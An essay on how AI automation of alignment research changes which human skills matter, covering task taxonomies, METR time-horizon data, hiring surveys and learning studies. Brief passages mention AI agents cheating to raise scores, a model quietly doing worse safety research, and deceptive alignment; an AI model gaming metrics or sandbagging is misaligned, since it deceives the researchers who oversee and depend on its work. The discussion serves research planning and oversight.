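# Which human skills stay valuable for alignment researchers as AI automates research

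## What alignment research consists of and which parts AI now does

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. In the experimental part of the field, researchers train models, look inside them for the mechanisms behind their behavior, and build tests for faults such as deception. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, since researchers still disagree about what exactly an aligned system would be and what evidence would show that someone had built one.

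Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves, and a newcomer could reasonably start by learning to program and run machine learning experiments. AI agents (models that use a computer to carry out tasks on their own) now do much of that work. Since 2024, the field has argued about what people should learn instead. One camp recommends learning research judgment (judging which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing or believing), setting research directions and managing AI agents. The other camp expects AI to take over those skills soon too, and recommends that researchers choose work that is useful now.

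### Four kinds of research task

AI is much better at some parts of alignment research than at others. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026) divides the work into four kinds.

Execution means carrying out research whose method, settings and measure of success have already been specified. An example from alignment is training a sparse autoencoder on a specified layer of a model, with settings chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits the model's internal activity into separate features for people to inspect.

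After the autoencoder produces its features, someone has to work out what a given feature represents. This is open-ended technical work, in that the goal is clear and the field is familiar, but nobody can write down the steps beforehand.

Formalization turns a vague concern into a precise claim that researchers can test or prove. For example, many researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other aims. To test for it, they need a definition precise enough that they can be confident the test detects deceptive alignment rather than a similar fault. Another example is a model's "persona", which might be defined as a state that the model's behavior tends to fall back into, a hidden variable, or a cluster of points in its internal activity. Researchers will run different experiments depending on which definition they choose.

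Strategic judgment means deciding which research directions are worth a team's or a field's time. One of Africa's examples is deciding whether a proposed scheme for handing alignment research over to AI would work in the conditions where it would be needed.

Five properties of a task, on Africa's account, determine how quickly AI automates it:

- whether people can verify the output cheaply
- whether the task has a clear specification
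- how fast and tight the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that type of work
- how many fields the work has to integrate

The autoencoder run does well on all five properties. A number shows within hours whether training worked, the instructions are complete, public code for similar jobs is plentiful, and the task falls entirely within machine learning. Choosing a research agenda does badly on all of them. It may take years to learn whether the choice was good, there are few worked examples to train on, and the decision draws on technical, empirical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. A task that does well on one property tends to do well on the others, which is why Africa can sort tasks into four kinds.

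Africa's example of a messier case in between is research at Google DeepMind on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth. The team is strong and can use automation, but progress has been slow. The debates run over many turns, each depending on the last, and the training signal is sparse and flawed. Some obstacles were also hard to foresee. For example, jurors' errors were so correlated that adding more jurors helped little.

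A task can also move from one kind of work to another. If someone invented a tool that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition, much of formalization would become ordinary technical work. The ranking of the two hardest kinds is based more on reasoning and conversations with people at the laboratories than on measurement. Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalization and asked readers to suggest one.

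### Why checking matters so much

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already argued in 2025 that the first of these properties is central, because research is easier to automate where people can evaluate its results. Developers can train a model directly on the evaluation signal. Even without such training, people who can tell good output from bad can keep adjusting the prompts, tools and workflow until the output improves. Where people can't tell, an AI system may get a high score by cheating, or people may not know what to make of its output.

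Carlsmith ranks research by how hard it is to evaluate. Tasks where the aim is to raise a number are the easiest. Empirical alignment research is harder, but it resembles normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often the only way to check it is for people to think about it.

Carlsmith argues that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. They usually have good grounds to believe that a human researcher is honestly trying to get things right, but they may lack such grounds for an AI system, so they have to rely more on the text itself. This is his reply to the objection that if human researchers could ever have solved alignment unaided, they must be able to recognize a solution, and so reading the AI's work with the same care should be enough. Researchers also disagree about which existing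 alignment work is good, which suggests that reading and thinking may not settle the question. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because automated empirical research could test and improve the methods that people would then use to evaluate conceptual research.

A verifiable task has a result that people can check easily and objectively, for instance with a benchmark or a proof checker. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear measure of success, and human judgment about it may be wrong.

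Some experimental work doesn't belong under the verifiable heading. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what the field is aiming for and how to measure it) and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. It
 counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research. In practice the same people often design the benchmark and run the experiments, and the design is often the hardest part. An agent that can raise a score on an alignment benchmark may be unable to tell whether the benchmark measures alignment. If agents take over running experiments first, good metrics become more valuable, because agents will put a great deal of effort into improving whatever metric people give them. With a poor metric, that effort could leave systems less aligned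 than a sensible guess would have.

Africa draws the line slightly differently, counting a new test for a specific behavior, such as telling users what they want to hear, as open-ended technical work. The two can still agree on most cases, since Africa also puts the definition of deceptive alignment under formalization. But the difference matters to someone choosing what to learn, because building evaluations is a common job in the field, and under Cotton-Barratt's division much of it belongs with the work that is harder to automate.

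### Where automation stands

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and measures difficulty by how long those people took. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

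The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

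Models did worse when METR tried them on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Cotton-Barratt counts this kind of work as conceptual. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at evaluation design, though. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

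Real work inside the laboratories looks harder than the benchmarks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the success rates by type of task that OpenAI released in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

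Taken at face value, OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would mean a time horizon of about three hours on its own research tasks, roughly a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's. The ratio is crude because the two organizations used different tasks and scoring, but its direction fits a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Africa's division also shouldn't be read too simply, because coding is a central part of execution and agents still fail at much of it when the system is complicated enough, as the failures on inference code show.

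People working with agents are getting faster, at least on tasks with a numerical score. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study tested only this one task, which is easy to score.

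The closest look at a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main public evidence for the speedup is a combined benchmark score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

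Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when models trained to reason at length arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance contributed to the late-2025 speedup.

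The kind of task matters more for the career question than the cause does. All these speed figures come from AI development in general, and mostly from work with clear answers. They apply well to running alignment experiments, which, as Cotton-Barratt notes, takes nearly the same abilities as running capabilities experiments, but they are weak evidence about formalization or strategic judgment. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

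### Comparative advantage

Even if agents become better than people at every kind of research task, a person's time could still be useful because of what economists call comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least other work by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does the task better. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | Experiments run in an hour | Or proposals assessed in an hour | Experiments given up per proposal assessed |
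|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent is faster at both running experiments and assessing proposals, but the person should still do the assessing if that lets the team run more experiments. Suppose the team has one hour of each worker's time and needs one proposal assessed. If the person spends the hour assessing it, the agent can run 20 experiments. If the agent assesses it, which takes half an hour, the agent has time for only 10 experiments and the person runs 1, for a total of 11.

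Africa uses the term in a similar way, calling formalization and strategic judgment the comparative advantage of Africa's own team. But the argument depends on the assumption that an hour of agent time spent on one task is an hour lost to another. That is plausible while agents are expensive, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. However, the person's hour of assessing in the example saves the team only half an hour of agent time, so it would be worth very little if agent time became very cheap. The example also depends on the person's and the agent's assessments being equally trustworthy, which people find difficult to establish for hard-to-supervise tasks.

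The person can also lose the comparative advantage in assessing proposals. If the agent learned to assess 40 proposals an hour and its rate for experiments stayed at 20 an hour, it would give up half an experiment for each assessment, while the person would give up one. The person would then do better to go back to running experiments, even though they had not become any worse at judging proposals.

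## The case for building judgment, research direction and agent management

Because AI agents speed up some parts of alignment research much more than others, the slow parts limit how much faster the whole can go. Computer engineers have a formula for this, which they call Amdahl's law. Suppose a share *p* of research time goes to work that AI makes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

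1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical 100-day project, execution takes 80 days, and choosing the question and interpreting the results take 20. If agents make execution 20 times faster, it takes 4 days. The other work still takes 20, so the project takes 24 days and is about 4.2 times faster. Choosing the question and interpreting the results now take up 83% of the project's time, up from 20%.

Faster agents would do little more for this team, because the project would still take 20 days even if execution took no time. But if the researchers became twice as fast at choosing and interpreting, the project would drop from 24 days to 14, a saving of 42%. Before the team had agents, the same improvement would have saved 10 days out of 100. The main argument for learning judgment now is that it is worth more when execution takes little time.

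A team can replace one kind of work with the other to some extent, although the formula assumes it can't. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay that is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research, proposes letting models try many things that a researcher with good taste would skip, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. Africa reports a view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine learning experiments, though less so in theoretical computer science. That would make taste less of a bottleneck. But if people have to do the filtering, ten times as many experiments could leave them with more work than before.

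*How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a similar pattern among bank tellers after cash machines arrived. Tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then fell, probably because online banking automated much more of the job. The guide also cites an economic model from Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then collapse once AI can do everything. If people remain necessary for even 1% of tasks, wages in that model keep rising. So the bottleneck argument depends on people remaining necessary for some of the work, but that share can be small.

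### How demand for researchers changed

MATS is a training program that places new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, funders and heads of organizations for MATS about the talent they needed. They described three archetypes:

- Iterators are strong experimenters who test ideas quickly and learn from each result.
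- Connectors link theory to experiment and often start new lines of research.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but contribute most by managing and communicating.

Safety teams at the large AI laboratories wanted Iterators most. They had experiments waiting to be run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, since most had formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to pursue it. Those with ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few organizations were looking for another Connector, and one interviewee complained that the field had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

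MATS Research did another 23 interviews in late 2025. Organizations still preferred Iterators for their open jobs, but most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over day-to-day experiments. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. In a comment under the report, an author added that the laboratories now want people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

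These employers' expectations could be wrong. A reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, because people who train as Connectors will struggle to find work if the jobs don't appear. MATS hadn't formally checked. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later, so the broad agreement in 2025 is some evidence of a real shift. Still, someone looking for a job at the time of the second report would have done better as an Iterator.

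Another reason to have one's own research direction doesn't depend on the job market. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (April 2024), Abram Demski argued that developers should build AI that works with alignment researchers instead of replacing them. Demski found the models of the time useful for programming but nearly useless for mathematical and philosophical work on alignment, where they agreed with everything and added little. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that complaint is out of date.

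Demski's other point, which has held up better, is that a team whose whole approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research still hasn't said what research the AI should speed up. Demski proposed pairing engineers who build AI tools with safety researchers who already have their own agenda and can test the tools on it. The researchers would give detailed corrections, so that they and the model learned from each other. Demski also thought companies were biased toward autonomous systems, partly because finished work is easier to collect as training data than records of people working together.

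### What to fund and what to learn

In March 2026, Africa based a forecast and a set of recommendations on the bottleneck argument. Africa predicted that AI would almost fully automate execution for most alignment work within 6 to 12 months, but wouldn't substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgment within 18 months, by September 2027. For formalization, Africa expected AI to help as a sparring partner, making people perhaps twice as productive, with no larger gain in that period. An AI system can suggest twenty ways to define a concern, but someone still has to decide which one captures it. The people working on three of the five research agendas on Africa's own team said they hadn't yet found the right precise questions.

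Africa therefore wants the team to focus on formalization and strategic judgment, and to build tools that take over execution. Africa also thinks grants to outside researchers should go to formalization and open-ended technical work, and that the field should stop funding people mainly to implement things. On hiring, Africa suggests considering people with management experience and, with low confidence, hiring many people with good taste.

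It is too early to score the forecast about judgment. It rested mostly on nobody claiming to have automated this work, which is fairly weak evidence. Africa also saw ways it could fail. For example, taste might turn out to come from general reasoning and search, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. Africa's middle scenario had time horizons doubling every 129 days, and the fast one every 90. METR's November figure works out to roughly 110 days, between the two. In the fast scenario, researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by mid-2027.

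80,000 Hours reaches similar advice for workers in general. It looks for skills that are hard for AI, needed for deploying AI, useful for making things people want much more of, and hard for other people to learn. Its list has six groups:

- using AI to solve real problems
- personal effectiveness, including social skills and learning quickly
- leadership, which covers management, strategy, entrepreneurship and expertise with research taste
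- communication and taste
- getting things done in government
- complex physical skills

The guide dates from 2025, so its descriptions of what AI can't do should be given less weight now. But its warning about expertise has become more relevant. The guide warns that the standard for expertise keeps rising as AI improves, so people should pursue it only if they can reach the front of their field quickly and stay there. It advises against long periods of training for the same reason. It suggests that spending a month or two learning to code may have become more valuable, even if spending years on it has become less so.

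### Managing agents in practice

Agent management means giving AI agents tasks, measures of success and resources, and checking what they return. Much of the work happens before the agent starts. According to *80,000 Hours*, it includes deciding which problem to work on, writing a clear specification, knowing where current models are weak and designing checks for errors.

The April 2026 LessWrong post *takes on automating alignment* recommends turning alignment problems into tasks with a score that an agent can try to improve. One example is testing whether certain training environments cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more broadly. A person might spend a few hours on the problem. An agent could then use a billion tokens (the pieces of text models read and write) to build environments and look for the effect, at about the same cost as the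 person's time.

Someone has to choose the score that guides the agent, and a score that looks sensible can steer it toward a worse result. The post suggests judging a method for filtering training data by how much it reduces misalignment per data point removed. Suppose one filter removes 1,000 examples and cuts the rate of misaligned answers from 10% to 6%, while another removes 10,000 and cuts it to 2%. The first scores five times better, but the second produces the safer model. Whether the added safety is worth losing another 9,000 examples depends on what those examples teach the model, which the score doesn't measure.

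Agents may also find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The post recommends keeping validation data (examples reserved for checking the result) where the agent can't reach it, and planting traps that reveal cheating. When Anthropic set agents to reduce faults such as deception in small models, it checked separately whether the models kept their other abilities, whether the improvement held up in an audit that used long conversations, and whether the method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A method that only raised the score on the original benchmark would probably fail at least one of these checks.

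A manager also needs a queue of tasks, because agents that finish overnight otherwise sit idle until someone thinks of the next one. Good experimenters already had this habit. Yams and colleagues noted in 2024 that experienced Iterators know exactly how they will use their computing resources as soon as those resources are free. Agents empty the queue faster, and filling it with experiments worth running still takes the same judgment.

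In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects that automating scored tasks will free people to build threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause harm), design new measures and interpret surprising results. The post also proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks to show researchers which tasks they can hand to which model. Such a benchmark might also reveal a model that does worse work on safety research without saying so, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

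In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said he hardly writes code any more and seldom reads it, according to an abridged transcript in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026). He gives Claude a broad question, has it produce charts and uses them to decide what to do next. A year earlier, he had needed to check every detail. He compared Claude to a graduate student who is excellent at carrying things out but noticeably weak in research intuition and judgment.

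### Can people learn judgment without doing the work?

Sohl-Dickstein did research for years before he stopped writing code. People starting now may never get that practice. If judgment comes from doing the work that agents have taken over, then advice to skip that work and learn judgment is self-defeating.

The MATS interviews give this objection some support. Senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones, because they could recognize badly designed code and correct the agent. Junior engineers often accepted the agent's code and built tangled programs that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations also have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. If they also cut junior execution jobs, newcomers will lose some of the jobs in which earlier researchers learned.

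How much this matters depends on the kind of judgment. Yams and colleagues found that Iterators develop taste by running many experiments while following the field's discussions. Connectors rely more on reading widely and arguing regularly with other researchers, and interviewees said that study and experiments alone weren't enough for them. Handing experiments to agents therefore threatens Iterators' learning more than Connectors'. Amplifiers learn mostly on the job, often outside alignment, so it should affect them least.

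Sohl-Dickstein advised young researchers to hand over execution to AI but keep doing the thinking themselves. He told them to use AI for objections and feedback on their writing, but never for the first draft, because people find out what they think by writing it down. Graduate students should understand what their code does but don't have to write every line, a change similar to programmers' move from punch cards to Python. They should also question a model's results, for instance by checking whether its charts are consistent and support its conclusion.

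Several experiments have tested whether people learn less when AI does the work, though all used programming or other short tasks. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks in a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored about 4 points lower. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on debugging, probably because the unassisted group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

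Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix and check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
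| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who gave it the whole task, and scored much higher. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more however they used the AI.

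That assistant was a chatbot. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested something closer to current practice. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent did better on this initial task but understood their own code much less well. Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent. The agent group did slightly better at this, but only because they started from better code. Once the analysis accounted for that, they did worse.

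Prior skill also mattered in a way that fits the MATS finding. With the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as the experts' code but understood less of it, a difference an employer couldn't have seen from the finished game alone.

Using AI can reduce how much people learn, and the loss can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while those without it scored 69%. But the students with AI scored lower on a quiz about the material, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). People may not notice the loss while they still have the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI help than they did later on their own.

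One reply is that people should be able to practice faster when experiments are quicker and easier to run. An experienced Iterator predicts how an experiment will turn out, and a newcomer could learn to do the same by writing down a prediction before each run and comparing it with the result. Someone who gets ten results a week instead of one can check ten times as many predictions and learn from the ones that were wrong.

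A little evidence suggests that AI doesn't always make people learn less, and that practice with quick feedback helps. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomized trial with 54 participants, people learned more from a hands-on environment where they wrote, ran and debugged code with AI help than from an ordinary chatbot using the same model. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomized trials, including one in which people who had used ChatGPT did substantially better on a later skill test taken without it. But none of these studies measured research judgment, and in *AI Cosmos* the learners still worked on the code themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether people develop research taste by directing agents and reading their results.

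Even if the reply is right, it covers only part of the problem. Researchers who can run experiments faster learn sooner which ones work, but they would still have to wait a long time to learn whether they chose a good research agenda, and Africa expects AI to take over that kind of judgment last.

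## The case that these skills will soon be automated too

AI could take over even the last of these skills within a few years, before a newcomer has had much use of it. The advice to build judgment also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people will pay for human work as long as it helps and that experts can tell which kinds of work will be hard for AI.

### What a comparative advantage is worth

Comparative advantage determines which job a person should do, but not how much the job pays. In the invented example above, the person was most useful assessing proposals, even though the agent could assess each one in half an hour, because the team had only one hour of agent time. A team that can buy more agent time could instead rent a second agent for half an hour.

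If an hour of agent time costs $100, the second agent can assess a proposal for $50, so the team has no reason to pay a person more than $50 an hour for the same work. That limit falls to $5 if agent time costs $10 an hour, and to 50 cents if it costs $1. The person still has a comparative advantage in assessing proposals, because they are worth ten times as much doing that as running experiments, but nobody could live on 50 cents an hour.

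One reply is that computing power is limited, so if companies want more agents than the available chips can run, they will bid up the price of agent time. Suppose agents become twice as fast at everything and the price doubles to $200 an hour because they get twice as much done. An assessment by an agent still costs $50, so the person's limit doesn't change. If agents become faster only at experiments, the price may rise while an assessment still takes them half an hour, which would make the person's time more valuable. This is the bottleneck argument again, and it too fails if agents also get much better at assessing.

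The other reply is that people must still decide what they want and which systems to trust. A team that can't tell whether the agent's assessment is honest may pay more for a human one, even if it is slower. This reply is stronger in alignment than in most fields, because alignment researchers are trying to find out whether people can trust AI systems.

But this work may need few people. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* (TAI is transformative AI) includes a job called "Intent Communicator", someone who finds out what customers and colleagues want and explains it to AI systems. These people need to understand the software well even if they never touch the code, but the paper forecasts that managing complex systems will eventually take significantly fewer of them.

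Oversight could shrink in a similar way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that people at AI companies are now like managers of AI employees. He said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that if the companies automate their research, people will be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and will depend on explanations that the AI systems write. A company with thousands of researchers needs only about ten directors, and they can't check much if they hear only what the staff tell them.

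### Specialties that looked safe

Mathematical theory recently looked like a good specialty for a human researcher. In March 2026, Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-scoped theoretical work 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. Given the forecast for experimental work, this would happen between March 2027 and March 2028. Africa concluded that people would remain essential for longer in theoretical computer science.

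On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in complexity theory. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast method can do it. Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* in October 2026 that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Africa counts finding a new proof strategy as open-ended technical work, which is harder than well-scoped work. AI did this at least five months before the date the forecast gave for automating well-scoped work.

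AI has produced many other proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI wasn't mainly finding counterexamples, which might have left the deeper work to people. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

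Almost nobody expected AI to progress this fast. In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reviewed his own predictions and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

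Todd had also made five formal forecasts of AI progress. Three were within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow:

| Benchmark | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd erred partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That mistake matters most here because people who advise building judgment rely on a similar gap between solving problems and choosing them.

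Both of Todd's misses were on tasks with checkable answers, though. His forecasts of revenue and of how much people would use AI at work were within range, and he was right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment by now. So his record is good evidence against betting that AI will stay bad at a checkable task, but weaker evidence about judgment and how quickly employers will stop hiring people.

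The proofs have the same limitation, because people had already posed these problems and decided that they mattered. An AI system can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded, but no such program can check whether a question was worth asking. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so the count can't show whether AI is good at finding important new questions.

AI will probably automate some of an alignment theorist's work sooner than the rest. Proving a new property of a debate protocol now looks like something AI will do well. The proofs are much less informative about another of Africa's examples, saying exactly what it would mean for one generation of AI to align the next. A theorist whose main strength is proving things has more reason to worry than one who is good at working out what to prove.

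Africa also has doubts about this distinction. What people call taste may be quick intuition that reaches answers a machine could find by searching step by step. Someone who picks the right proof strategy out of a hundred seems to have taste, but a system that tries all hundred will find it too. The 2026 proofs make it more plausible that search can replace taste in choosing methods, and in Anthropic's experiment on reducing faults in small models, ideas from experienced researchers didn't help the agents. But a search needs a way to recognize success, and in formalization that still takes human judgment.

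AI could also make human judgment less valuable without acquiring it. Some of the optimists whose views Africa reports think strategic judgment is mostly unnecessary. They think a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) could rest on several independent lines of evidence that people can check. Researchers would then mainly need to collect and weigh a lot of evidence, and AI agents can do much of the collecting. Others suspect this works only if showing that a superhuman system is safe doesn't require a superhuman argument. Africa treats this question as open, and it seems at least as important to the value of judgment as whether AI can learn taste.

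Some people now expect what happened in mathematics to happen in AI research. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence (AI better than the best people at essentially everything) was at least most of a decade away. After watching AI improve on verifiable tasks, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The inference is reasonable because much AI research aims to improve a measurable score, but it is less convincing for the parts of alignment where nobody has agreed on what to measure.

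### Skills that may arrive too late

If Patel is right about the timing, a skill that takes years to learn could be obsolete before the learner has used it. Nikola Jurkovic plans for even less time in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), dated November 13. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do on computers. Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically during 2027, and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

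The main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Jurkovic cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comparison of that speedup with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which AI research doesn't reach the same speedup until around March 2027. Jurkovic concludes that AI's research abilities are improving faster than in the scenario. But METR's estimate was rough, and in October Todd cited an estimate that events overall had moved only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

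On this timeline, Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. For nontechnical people, and plausibly for many technical ones, the best option is then to press AI companies or the California government for one. For technical people outside the companies, Jurkovic recommends two kinds of work:

- measuring what a pause would depend on, such as AI progress, how far companies have automated their research and how they divide up their computing power
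- investigating incidents, misalignment, loss of control and hidden capabilities from inside the companies

Technical staff at the companies should give these outsiders the access and staff time they need.

Jurkovic would still keep some people working on alignment and control (preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they aren't aligned), in case superintelligence does arrive soon. Jurkovic would have them prioritize the first automated researchers, since these systems will carry on the research after people stop. They should also try to make companies more willing to make sacrifices for safety, such as giving safety work more computing power or keeping models' written reasoning readable even if that makes the models less capable.

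This work takes a lot of judgment. Measuring how far a company has automated its research, as METR tried to do at Anthropic, requires deciding what counts as automation and which evidence to believe. So Jurkovic and the people who recommend building judgment value similar abilities, but they disagree about whether someone who doesn't yet have those abilities should spend years acquiring them.

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), Jurkovic advised people to "speedrun everything". People who plan to do one thing to prepare for another should consider trying the second thing now. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an unrelated machine learning company to earn credentials might apply to an AI company directly. Researchers outside the companies should also weight a project's value by the chance that a company will use the results.

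In that scenario, people can no longer contribute to technical research by the end of 2028, but they still make the high-level decisions. Jurkovic warned that the work might fail, even with well-meaning agents, if the person who sets their research plan is confused about AI safety. Good judgment would therefore matter a great deal in a handful of jobs, and most of those jobs would probably go to people who already have good judgment.

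One reader asked whether anyone could still affect the outcome if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that people might be able to change less, but that each new person would add proportionally more to a small field. Another reader offered to bet that superintelligence wouldn't arrive by mid-2029. Jurkovic declined for the time being, partly because the winnings might be worth little if superintelligence did arrive by then.

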